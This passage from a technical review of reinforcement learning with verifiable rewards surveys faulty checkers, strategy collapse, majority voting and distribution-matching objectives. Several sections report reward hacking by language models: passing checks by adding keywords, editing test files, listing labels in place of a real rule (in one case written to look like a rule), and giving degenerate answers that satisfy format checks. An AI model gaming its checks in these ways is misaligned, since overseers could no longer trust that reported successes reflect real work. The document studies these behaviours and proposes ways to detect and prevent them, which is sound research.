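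Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a theory for this kind of noise. They define J as the chance that the check passes a right answer minus the chance that it passes a wrong one. If J is positive, noise slows learning but the model still ends up right, whereas if J is negative, the model gets steadily worse. In their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model and artificial noise, learning changed direction at J = 0, as predicted.

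This theory assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, which is false when a check has fixed faults. In the earlier example where the more common accepted answer is wrong, the right answer has a probability of 0.126 after three steps, the accepted error 0.564 and the rejected answers 0.309. The check passes every right answer and 65% of the wrong ones, so J is +0.35, yet the right answer loses probability at the next step. If each wrong answer passed 65% of the time at random, every one of them would receive less reward on average than the right answer, but here the accepted error always passes and receives just as much.

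In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested random and consistent errors in the check on sums of decimal numbers, using models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. Random errors only delayed learning. Consistently rejecting right answers in a certain format also only delayed it, because the models learned to avoid that format. Consistently accepting wrong answers did lasting harm. When the check accepted answers that were merely close, nearly every wrong answer the models gave was passing by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving.

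In other runs, the check passed any response that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it to mostly sound working, and their accuracy levelled off below that of ordinary training. When it was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero because the models adopted a style of response that replaced the arithmetic. Complete collapse was possible even when the check rarely passed a wrong answer at the start, so Egashira and colleagues conclude that the initial error rate can't be used to judge whether a check is safe to train on.

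Plesner and colleagues say that their random noise does not represent persistent blind spots, but one of their runs suggests what such blind spots can do. When a 4-billion-parameter language model judged the programs instead of the tests, the true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's score rose. The true score peaked at 0.900 with the real tests and at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. They did only one run with each judge, and the judges may differ in more than their blind spots.

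The best evidence for inheritance comes from faults that developers did not plant. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) used a public set of programming tasks with about three tests each, which some wrong programs pass. One group of models trained on these tests and another on a stricter set of about 105 tests per task, with everything else the same. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance. After 400 steps of GRPO, the models trained on the weak tests were only 0.20 points less accurate on unseen tasks, and a loss of more than 0.75 points was unlikely.

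The share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. About half of these programs were actually wrong, while the others failed for reasons such as invalid test inputs or time limits. Zhang sampled from the models before training and found that they already produced most of the same wrong outputs. Two other model families gave similar results, and training for twice as long did not increase the share either.

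This is convincing evidence that natural faults need not take over quickly, but the models had little opportunity to change. They had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and training raised the main family's accuracy on unseen tasks by only 1.6 to 2.9 points. A loss of 0.75 points would matter compared with gains that small. A policy that changes so little will also keep most of its original behaviour, good and bad.

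Li and colleagues suggest that the studies differ in how many tasks each error works on. The faults in Zhang's tests are specific to individual tasks, whereas a keyword earns reward on every question. So does editing the file that contains the tests, a trick studied by Khalifa and colleagues (2026). According to Li and colleagues, demonstrations of that trick in about 1% of the supervised training data were enough for reinforcement learning to amplify it.

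The pattern fits, but nobody has measured how widely the errors are shared in any of these larger experiments. Under the multiplication model, errors specific to one task should have declined at moderate learning rates, but in Zhang's result they mostly stayed level. The studies also differ in model size, step size and length of training, any of which could affect the outcome.

The multiplication task also leaves out errors that share a method but not an answer, which may matter most in long reasoning. Its answers have two digits, so a shared error has to be the same string each time. A reasoning model could repeat a faulty method, such as ignoring unusual inputs, that produces a different wrong program for every task. The errors would look unrelated when comparing the programs' text, but their updates might still reinforce one another. Li and colleagues propose measuring this from the gradients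 of a real language model, and Zhang's published responses would be a good starting point.

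## What happens to the reasoning itself

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a faulty method that can pass a weak check on every task in a test of logical reasoning.

### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

The test describes a set of toy trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and asks for a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. A program that only compares labels accepts such a list, although the list can't be used to classify new trains. In one case GPT-5 wrote a list in the form of a rule, saying that a train is eastbound if it has any of several named cars. Helff and colleagues see this as a possible sign of concealment. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5 wrote the list as a rule because the task asked for a rule.

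To detect such shortcuts, they checked each answer twice, once on the original task and once on a copy in which the trains and cars have new names but the same features. A real rule passes both checks, while a list passes only the original one. They gave each model 1,000 tasks in four levels of difficulty, with one attempt at each:

| Model | Shortcuts, all 1,000 tasks | Shortcuts, hardest 250 | Hardest 250 solved with a real rule |
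|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 184 | 3% |
| Olmo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | 13 | 7 | 2% |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 1% |

Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained with RLVR. The models they class as trained without RLVR never took the shortcut, even on tasks those models nearly always failed. But the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three Olmo models trained with RLVR never took the shortcut either. The two larger Olmo models give the most informative comparison, because version 3.1 had more reinforcement learning in the same set-up.

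A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, changing only the check. With the label check, rewards on the original and renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. The reward on the original tasks then kept rising while the reward on the renamed tasks levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero. Renaming the objects is an easy fix, although this experiment compared only one pair of runs.

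The test checks only the final rule, so it doesn't show whether a model looked for a pattern and gave up or never looked. The shortcuts were most common on hard tasks and at high reasoning effort, which suggests that models often turn to listing after failing to find a pattern.

### Right answers from wrong steps

In mathematics, checking only the final answer cannot detect faults in the steps. *FAPO* (2025) found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of the responses with correct answers from various models before reinforcement learning. Such responses persisted throughout the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They seemed to help early on, when the model could not yet write many sound solutions, but later, rewarding them held the model back. Penalising them slowed early gains but improved final performance.

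*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that the reasoning behind correct answers was worst on questions the model rarely solved. It stayed poor during training on the questions that the model failed to learn. GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning, and may have made more mistakes on hard questions. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) also used human reviewers. It studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been rewarded only for correct answers, and sorted its faulty solutions into six types. In one type, the "miracle step", the model jumps to a crucial result or the final answer in a way that the reviewers could not connect to the preceding text. The model may do this because it has memorised the answer.

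These studies are good evidence that training on answers preserves bad reasoning, but not that it makes bad reasoning more common.

### Too little text and too much

Checks on format can reward responses with almost no reasoning or content. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied requests with an added constraint that a program can test. Language-model judges gave DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request 9.33 out of 10. When the request also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the program's check, but the judges gave it 2.00.

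Yoon and colleagues then used GRPO to train models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on such checks. Averaged over five model settings, the constraint score rose from 27 to 45 out of 100, while the judges' rating fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

When they also rewarded responses that were likely under the starting model given the request alone, the policy repeated phrases, much as Hu's PPO model had repeated the question. Their remedy, CALIF, gives a small fixed bonus when a response's likelihood falls between those of two reference responses, one written with the constraint and one without it. A response gets no reward at all if its likelihood is above that range. CALIF raised the constraint score to 35 and kept the rating at 4.6.

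The direction of the change therefore depends on the grader, since rubrics and sufficiency checks encouraged padding instead. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) attributes both excess length and unfaithful reasoning to the same conflict between the proxy reward and reasoning quality.

### Strategy collapse and the late drop in accuracy

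Even sound reasoning can become narrower, and Huang and colleagues argue that this narrowing eventually makes it fail. They trained Qwen and Phi models with GRPO, its variants DAPO and GSPO, and GRPO with either a KL or a Jensen–Shannon penalty. Accuracy rose for a while and then dropped abruptly with all five recipes. They also found that distinct methods had become harder to elicit by prompting.

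Their grouping of responses into strategies starts from the gradient of each response's log-probability, U. With a learning rate of η, reinforcing response j with advantage A_j changes the log-probability of response i by approximately

$$\eta\, A_j\, (U_i \cdot U_j)$$

The coupling between responses i and j is the product U_i · U_j. Two responses are neighbours if their coupling is positive and their couplings with each other response in the sample differ by no more than 5% of the largest coupling. Responses with exactly the same neighbours form a strategy.

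To compare these strategies with human solution methods, Huang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro label the methods in a Qwen model's correct solutions. Couplings were strongly positive between solutions that used the same method and weak or negative between solutions that used different methods.

They explain the drop with two theorems. The first states that, while test accuracy stays strictly between 0% and 100%, training will very probably put nearly all of a question's probability on one strategy, in far fewer steps than a response has tokens. It assumes long responses, a very small learning rate, strategies that stay fixed from the start of training, and plain gradient descent instead of AdamW.

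The proof also treats the size of U as growing in proportion to the response's length, which looks doubtful. When a policy samples its own responses, each token's gradient averages zero given the preceding text, so the gradients partly cancel and their total typically grows with the square root of the length. For 10,000 tokens, that is 100 times a typical token's gradient rather than 10,000 times, so any concentration would probably be slower than the theorem states.

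The second theorem gives a minimum number of usable strategies for a given accuracy, of the order of

$$m\, N^{P - \gamma}$$

Here m is the smallest number of strategies that any question has at the start, N is the number of test questions, P is the accuracy, and γ is the share of questions for which one of the model's possible answers is also the correct answer to another question. The theorem requires γ to be small. Huang and colleagues argue that training removes strategies until the number falls below this minimum m, and that accuracy then collapses.

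The formula does not seem to force a collapse. GRPO brought Qwen3-4B to 43.3% on the 30 questions of AIME 2026. With m at 4 (Huang's estimate) and γ at zero, the minimum is about 17 strategies for the whole test. A model left with one strategy per question would still have 30. The theorem also leaves out a constant factor, so it does not establish exactly how many strategies are enough.

### The warning index and Mesh Learning

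Tracking strategies during training would require too much computation, so Huang and colleagues propose a cheaper warning signal, the Mirrored Entanglement Index (MEI). For each response, v_i is the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's logits, and the index for a group of G responses is

$$\text{MEI} = \frac{\left\|\sum_{i=1}^{G} v_i\right\|^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{G} \|v_i\|^2}$$

The index is 1 when the gradients are unrelated and G, the number of responses, when they are identical. The alarm threshold is 1.013, three standard deviations above the usual value before reinforcement learning. For 16 responses with gradients of equal length, this corresponds to an average cosine similarity of less than 0.001, so the alarm is very sensitive. In a GRPO run, the index crossed the threshold well before accuracy dropped and rose sharply just before the drop. The crossing therefore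 gave ample warning but did not indicate when the drop would come.

Mesh Learning is their method for preventing the collapse. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes short descriptions of four methods for each question. The model then generates a separate set of responses to each description. An added penalty compares how much each method's correct responses have gained in log-probability since the start, restraining methods that have gained more and promoting those that have gained less. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy averaged over four attempts was, in per cent:

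| Training | AIME 2026 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 21.6 | 62.5 | 13.7 |
| GRPO | 43.3 | 40.0 | 81.6 | 38.9 |
| GRPO with the method descriptions only | 43.3 | 40.0 | 81.6 | 37.8 |
| Best of the five recipes on each test | 43.3 | 43.3 | 84.3 | 45.8 |
| Mesh Learning | 56.7 | 48.3 | 86.8 | 47.9 |

The descriptions alone did not help, so the balancing penalty appears to matter. Three of the four scores with descriptions equal plain GRPO's to one decimal place, which is odd for separate runs. Qwen2.5-7B gained less, 1.6 to 3.4 points over the best alternative. The Phi model gained 3.3 to 11.5 points over GRPO and DAPO. The largest gain in the table is on a test of only 30 questions.

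Mesh Learning kept the index low and avoided the drop. This supports Huang's explanation but doesn't establish that losing strategies causes the drop, because the balancing penalty also ties the policy to its starting model and the method descriptions change the prompts. Either could make training more stable.

The index has a similar problem as evidence, because any failure that makes the responses more alike would raise it, whatever its cause. Matched experiments have shown that small numerical differences between the generating and training software can also make reward fall sharply late in a run. In the ModeBench experiments, models lost most of their variety while still giving valid answers. A stronger test would be to restrict a healthy model to one good method per question and check whether accuracy collapses. Another would be to repeat Huang's runs without the numerical mismatch.

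### One format from pretraining

A policy can also settle on one way of writing its solutions. In most studies, researchers cannot trace a format to its source because developers rarely publish their pretraining data. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining models from scratch. Their data included solutions to school mathematics problems from three datasets, each with a recognisable format: TinyGSM uses Python code, OpenMathInstruct1 uses a different style of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary language.

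They then trained the models with PPO, rewarding only correct answers. A model with 150 million parameters switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format within the first pass over the questions, just as its accuracy rose the most. Later training refined smaller habits, such as which quotation marks the model used in its code. GRPO produced the same convergence but was less stable.

Models trained with PPO did not always converge on their most common solution format or their most accurate one. One model began with 62% of its solutions in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but ended up using TinyGSM's. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the initial proportions were similar and TinyGSM's format was still more accurate. But this model ended up using OpenMathInstruct1's format, and its overall accuracy fell.

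The equation for ordinary gradient ascent allows both outcomes. Suppose that the two formats start at 62% and 28% of responses, the other 10% are always wrong, and the rarer format is right 30% of the time. If the common format is right 25% of the time, the rarer one gains on it at first. If the common format is right 28% of the time, it pulls further ahead, even though it is less accurate.

Zhao's models with 1 billion parameters do not fit this simple calculation. One of them settled on ordinary language, which was initially its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM's. If success rates were fixed, ordinary language should have become less common relative to TinyGSM's format at the start. This model probably became better at solving problems in ordinary language during training.

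With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.001, the smaller model kept some solutions in another format, reached about the same accuracy and avoided the decline in pass@64.

There is evidence that training narrows the content of the reasoning as well as changing its format. *BODHI* (2026) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with counterparts trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. Where a solution could continue in several ways, all four reinforcement-trained models spread their probability less widely than their counterparts over continuations with different meanings. In three of the four, this reduction was larger than the reduction in variety of wording, although for one of the three the difference could be due to chance.

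Much of the narrowing is unnecessary for accuracy. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compared the first 300 characters of responses from Qwen3-4B. Sets of 16 responses had an average of 15.6 different openings from the base model and 3.2 after reinforcement learning. The number of different final answers fell much less, from 9.4 to 8.0. A hybrid that took only selected token choices from the trained model had 9.7 different openings and was nearly as accurate as the trained model on a single attempt (19.0% compared with 19.8%).

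Reinforcement learning isn't always the main cause of lost diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much Olmo 3 models' final answers varied in meaning after each stage of training. The reasoning version lost 62% of the base model's diversity when it learned to imitate reasoning written by two other models. Later reinforcement learning restored 4 points. When the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, it kept 93% of its diversity on average. Karouzos and colleagues removed the chains of thought before measuring, so the reasoning itself may have narrowed more or less than the answers.

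### Voting when samples share an error

In majority voting, also called self-consistency, a model answers the same question several times and returns its most common answer. It works well when the wrong answers disagree with one another. Take a model that gets a question right 40% of the time. Its wrong answers might be spread evenly over 12 alternatives, or they might all be the same:

| Number of votes | Vote is right, errors spread over 12 answers | Vote is right, all errors identical |
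|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 65% | 32% |
| 15 | 94% | 21% |
| 51 | over 99.9% | 7% |

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) defines the vote margin as the probability of the right answer minus that of the most common wrong one. The margin is +0.35 in the middle column and −0.20 in the last. More votes make the most probable answer more likely to win, whether or not it is right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most of the hard science questions it tested.

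Training can make single responses more accurate while making majority voting less accurate. If the right answer's share of responses rises from 40% to 45%, but all the wrong responses now give the same answer, that answer has 55% and will usually win the vote. Losing solution methods does not cause this by itself, because different correct methods lead to the same answer.

Williams, Tureci and Narasimhan (2026), in *Adapter Thickets*, measured the effect with 160 votes per question. They trained small sets of added weights, called adapters, with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems, and tested the models on five benchmarks. The table gives averages over three runs, with the standard deviation of the vote after training:

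| Model | Change in single-response accuracy | Vote before training | Vote after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | +7.3 points | 51.3% | 51.6% ± 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | +1.0 | 63.8% | 59.0% ± 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | +0.7 | 69.5% | 67.8% ± 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | +9.7 | 55.6% | 51.5% ± 3.2 |

The largest loss, on the 3-billion-parameter model, is smaller than the standard deviation of its runs, so the individual figures are uncertain. The trend over training is stronger evidence. On all four models, the vote's accuracy peaked by step 125 of about 500 and then fell by 1.4 to 7.0 points, while responses increasingly failed on the same questions. Williams and colleagues measured whether responses failed on the same questions, not whether they gave the same wrong answers, but both limit what a vote can correct.

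With 16 votes, the trained models did about as well as the untrained ones on average, but with 160 they were 2.6 points behind. When Williams and colleagues split the same training among several adapters and pooled their answers, the pooled vote was better than a single adapter's in all 16 comparisons. The harm seems to come from concentrating the training in one policy.

Voting accuracy can also improve with PPO training. All five of Zhao's larger models scored higher on MATH-500 when voting over 64 responses after they were trained on easier problems. One model's single-response accuracy rose from 33.4% to 43.6% and its voting accuracy from 46.2% to 52.8%, so the gain from voting shrank from 12.8 points to 9.2. The gain also shrank for the other four models.

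*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. Both modes use the same weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter model's wrong answers matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off.

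But reasoning also reduced the average share of questions on which most answers were wrong from 37% to 14%, so there were fewer questions on which a shared wrong answer could win the vote. On MATH-500, models with and without reasoning both gained about a quarter of the accuracy still available when the number of votes rose from one to eight. A smaller gain from voting may therefore mean only that there were fewer errors to correct.

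Voting helps less when a model acts over many steps. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), voting added at most 2 points, because an early wrong action often led every attempt to the same wrong result. Answering only when all three attempts agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left about 40–45% of the tasks unanswered.

### Search over similar candidates

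A program that can recognise a right answer can only choose from the responses a model generates. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that GRPO makes this kind of search less effective by training models to produce near-duplicates. If 16 responses begin in only three ways, they probably contain far fewer than 16 different ideas. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning reduced the number of different answers even on questions the model had not yet solved, where new attempts are most useful.

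The best search method may also change. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) predicts that models with little diversity benefit more from refining a few lines of reasoning in depth, while base models benefit more from trying many. It cites earlier work that fits this pattern, but those studies used different models and methods.

### What narrowing gains

*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) studied factual questions that models answered without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning produced large gains, but voting over 8 to 64 responses from the original models made no meaningful difference. Voting can only select the most common answer, and training can change which answer that is.

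How useful the change is depends on how many responses a user can generate per question. In Williams's experiment, training raised the Llama model's accuracy on a single response by nearly 10 percentage points, to about 39%. The untrained model reached 55.6%, but only with 160 responses per question.

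## Training a model to match a distribution

To get reliable answers without losing variety, a developer can use distribution matching, which trains the policy to produce responses in specified proportions instead of maximising average reward. In the simplest version, a response with twice the reward of another should appear twice as often. GFlowNets are the best-known way to do this, and several newer methods target other proportions.

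### The balance condition

Suppose every response y has a positive reward R(y). The policy π samples in proportion to reward if there is a single number Z such that, for every response,

$$Z\,\pi(y) = R(y)$$

Probabilities add up to 1, so adding this equation over all responses shows that Z must be the total reward. Taking logarithms and squaring the difference between the two sides gives the trajectory-balance loss:

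$$L(y) = \left(\log Z + \log \pi(y) - \log R(y)\right)^2$$

Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible texts, so training treats log Z as an extra parameter and adjusts it together with the policy. (GFlowNets that build molecules need a further factor, because several orders of construction can lead to the same molecule. For text the factor is 1.)

Take three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 1 and 1. The total is 4, so the loss is zero for all three only when their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The table shows the loss for four combinations of policy and Z:

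| Probabilities of A, B, C | Z | Loss for A | Loss for B or C | Average loss over the policy's own samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.998, 0.001, 0.001 | 2 | 0.00 | 38.6 | 0.08 |

In the first row, gradient descent raises both Z and the probability of A. It stops at the third row, where the average reward is 1.5. A policy that always answered A would earn 2, so matching gives up some reward for variety. Developers can shift this balance by raising the rewards to a power. Squaring them gives 4, 1 and 1, which raises A's probability to two thirds.

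The policy in the last row has almost collapsed onto A, and Z has settled at 2, the reward of A alone. The loss for B and C is very large, but the policy draws one of them only once in 500 samples, so its average loss is half that of the uniform policy in the first row. A low training loss therefore doesn't show that a policy has found every mode.

### Scoring unfinished chains

Hu and colleagues used a variant in 2023 that balances parts of a chain as well as the whole. Write z₁…zᵢ for the first i tokens of a chain, R(z₁…zᵢ) for the reward if the chain stops there, and q(stop | z₁…zᵢ) for the policy's probability of stopping. Let F be the total reward of all chains that begin with those tokens. Under perfect matching, the fraction of F that belongs to the chain that stops immediately equals the probability of stopping, so F is R divided by q(stop). The same reasoning applies to a longer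 beginning, z₁…zⱼ, and the policy's token probabilities link the two totals:

$$\frac{R(z_1 \ldots z_i)}{q(\text{stop} \mid z_1 \ldots z_i)} \prod_{k=i+1}^{j} q(z_k \mid z_1 \ldots z_{k-1}) = \frac{R(z_1 \ldots z_j)}{q(\text{stop} \mid z_1 \ldots z_j)}$$

The sub-trajectory-balance loss takes the logarithm of both sides, squares the difference, and sums over every pair i < j. Z no longer appears, so there is no extra quantity to learn. A chain of 20 tokens has 21 possible stopping points, counting the empty chain, so it supplies 210 conditions instead of one, which helps to locate the tokens that violate the balance condition.

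The method needs a positive reward for every unfinished chain. Hu and colleagues got this reward from a language model, which can assign a likelihood to any text. A program that checks only the final answer would give most unfinished chains a reward of zero, whose logarithm is undefined. Later work on long reasoning returned to the whole-response loss.

### FlowRL

*FlowRL* applies trajectory balance to chains of up to about 8,000 tokens. Its target multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(c·r̂), where r̂ is the reward after GRPO's group normalisation and c is 15. (The paper writes β for c, but a larger c means a weaker tie to the reference model, the opposite of β in a KL penalty.) The loss is

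$$w\left(\log Z(x) + \frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - c\,\hat{r}\right)^2$$

A small network predicts log Z for each prompt x. Dividing by the response length |y| prevents long responses from producing very large gradients. The weight w corrects for responses sampled from a slightly older policy. It is the ratio of the response's probability under the current policy to its probability under that older policy, clipped as in PPO.

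FlowRL's goal is similar to that of ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The paper proves that the trajectory balance loss has the same average gradient as the reverse KL divergence to its target distribution. Apart from length normalisation and reward rescaling, this target is the optimal policy for ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty coefficient of 1/15. Any advantage over PPO with that penalty must therefore come from those two adjustments or from how training approaches the target.

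The length division changes the target a great deal. If all responses have length L, it multiplies c by L, as Liu and colleagues show in *GFlowRL*. For responses of 1,000 tokens, the loss then corresponds to a KL penalty of 1/15,000, which barely restrains the policy. If the policy makes one such response e^100 times as likely as the reference model does, the middle term of the loss rises by only 0.1, while the reward terms for a right and a wrong response differ by about 35 in a group with two right out of eight. When every response in a group is right, the reward terms are equal and only this weak penalty remains, so it may still preserve some variety on easy questions.

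If lengths vary, the target also favours longer correct responses. Suppose the reference model gives two correct responses a probability of 10% each, one with 500 tokens and the other with 1,000. The balanced policy gives the shorter one 27% and the longer one 73%. Liu and colleagues consider this distortion mild, since lengths vary only modestly within a group on reasoning tasks.

With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, FlowRL averaged 48.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO. PPO beat FlowRL on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The baselines look weak in places; for example, GRPO lowered the model's Minerva score from 27% to 19%. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li and colleagues ran FlowRL on a different Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, where it averaged 40.2%, behind GRPO's 42.5%.

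The sampling correction also accounts for much of FlowRL's accuracy. Removing the weight w lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 35.6% to 26.7%, well below PPO and GRPO, so FlowRL's lead over them can't be attributed to the matching objective alone.

### Replacing the learned total

In GFlowRL, published in July 2026, Liu and colleagues replaced the output of the network that predicts log Z with random numbers from a normal distribution, and average accuracy rose slightly. The learned network also made training unstable. In FlowRL's published logs, the gradient norm exceeded one million in 55 of 421 steps, while GRPO's stayed below about 6.

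The result is less damaging to the theory than it sounds. In trajectory balance, log Z multiplies the gradient of the response's log-probability, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples. Replacing log Z with any number that doesn't depend on the response therefore leaves the average update and the target distribution unchanged, though a good value reduces noise in the updates, like the baseline in PPO. With the length division, the average update is only approximately unchanged.

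GFlowRL estimates the total from the G responses already sampled for each prompt:

$$\log \hat{Z}(x) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(c\,r_i + \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)\right)$$

If the policy matched the undivided target exactly, every term in the sum would equal log Z. GFlowRL keeps the length division and adds a limit on how much any one response's imbalance can affect an update. Without that limit, average accuracy fell by 3.9 points. The table gives results for 7-billion-parameter models:

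| Method | Average on six mathematics benchmarks | Codeforces programming rating | Diversity score, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.0% | 887 | |
| PPO | 32.0% | 1403 | 1.15 |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 1314 | 1.21 |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 1549 | 2.64 |
| FlowRL with random log Z | 36.2% | | |
| GFlowRL | 40.9% | 1646 | 3.93 |

GFlowRL also trained two larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. FlowRL failed to converge on either model. GFlowRL's lead over GRPO shrank to 2.5 points on the 30-billion-parameter model and about 1 point on the 235-billion-parameter model, although the larger model trained for only 30 steps with GFlowRL, compared with 100 with GRPO.

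The diversity scores need more caution than the accuracy figures. They come from a language model that compared responses to the same problem. FlowRL's paper used this method on AIME problems and included both correct and incorrect responses. At both model sizes, fewer than a quarter of FlowRL's AIME attempts were correct, so most of the variety being scored was among wrong answers.

### Raising the reward of unlikely answers

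When correct answers earn equal rewards, a KL-penalised optimum keeps the reference model's odds between them, however lopsided they are. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* proposes a correction called mode anchored reward augmentation, or MARA. In each batch, the algorithm takes the good response that the reference model finds most likely as an anchor, z. "Good" means that the reward reaches a chosen threshold. Every good response y then gets the reward

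$$\bar{R}(y) = R(z) + \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

and the other responses keep their original rewards. The bonus exactly cancels the reference model's preference. Substituting it into the formula for the optimum gives π_ref(z)·exp(R(z)/β) for every good response, up to the same constant, so all of them become equally likely.

The changes can be tiny. Suppose the three routes in the multiplication example were single responses with probabilities 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and β were 0.04. The second would then receive a bonus of 0.028 and the third a bonus of 0.072.

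GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on a simpler version of the random-integer task, in which a 3-billion-parameter model received a reward of 1 for writing either "1" or "2" in the right format. With ordinary KL-penalised training, all but one of the runs converged on a single answer, usually "1", which the original model preferred. With MARA, many runs gave both answers almost equally often, with no loss of correctness. Equal rewards should have preserved the original model's odds between the two answers, so the ordinary runs collapsed further than their objective required. The training updates must therefore have contributed to the collapse, along with the objective's target distribution.

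Gains on open-ended tasks were smaller. On creative questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model trained with MARA gave an average of 4.1 or 4.6 functionally distinct answers, depending on the direction of the KL penalty, compared with 4.0 both before training and after training with GRPO. Its answers were no more diverse in meaning than GRPO's, as measured with text embeddings. In two molecular design tasks, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules than REINVENT, the standard algorithm, but they were no more varied in structure.

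A uniform target is also questionable for long reasoning. A response's probability shrinks with every token, so a correct response with 200 nats less log-probability than the anchor would receive a bonus of 8 at β = 0.04, eight times the reward for being right. Far more correct texts are long and rambling than short, so a uniform policy would write mostly long, rambling ones. A smaller β reduces the bonus but leaves the target uniform. MARA seems better suited to short answers, unless it is modified to equalise the probabilities of methods instead of texts.

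### Dividing by frequency

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the share of the group that gave the same final answer:

$$\tilde{r}(o) = \frac{r(o)}{\max(\hat{p}(o),\ \varepsilon)}$$

Here o is the answer, p̂(o) is its share of the group, and ε prevents extreme values. Suppose six of eight responses give one correct answer and two give another. Each of the six receives a reward of 1.33, and each of the two receives 4, so the total reward for each answer is 8. The rest of GRPO stays the same.

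With exact probabilities and ordinary gradient ascent, the logit of answer i changes at the rate

$$r_i - p_i \sum_k r_k$$

which is zero when each probability is proportional to its reward. For the answers with rewards 2, 1 and 1, that again means 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If the policy has nearly collapsed, with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, A's logit falls at a rate of 1.92 and the other two rise at 0.96. The correction is strong precisely where ordinary gradient ascent would reinforce the winner. It is also the update that supervised training would make on examples containing the answers in the proportions 2:1:1, so inverse probability scaling minimises a forward KL, although the paper does not describe it this way.

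The main test used HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with a known, finite list of valid answers, such as all the causal graphs that fit some data. A program can therefore count how many each model finds:

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

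This is the clearest evidence that changing the target can preserve modes. FlowRL found fewer valid answers than GRPO in two of the three domains, which contradicts the impression given by its judged diversity. The figures come from a rival method's paper, but they are consistent with the calculation that FlowRL's division by length leaves almost no pull towards the target.

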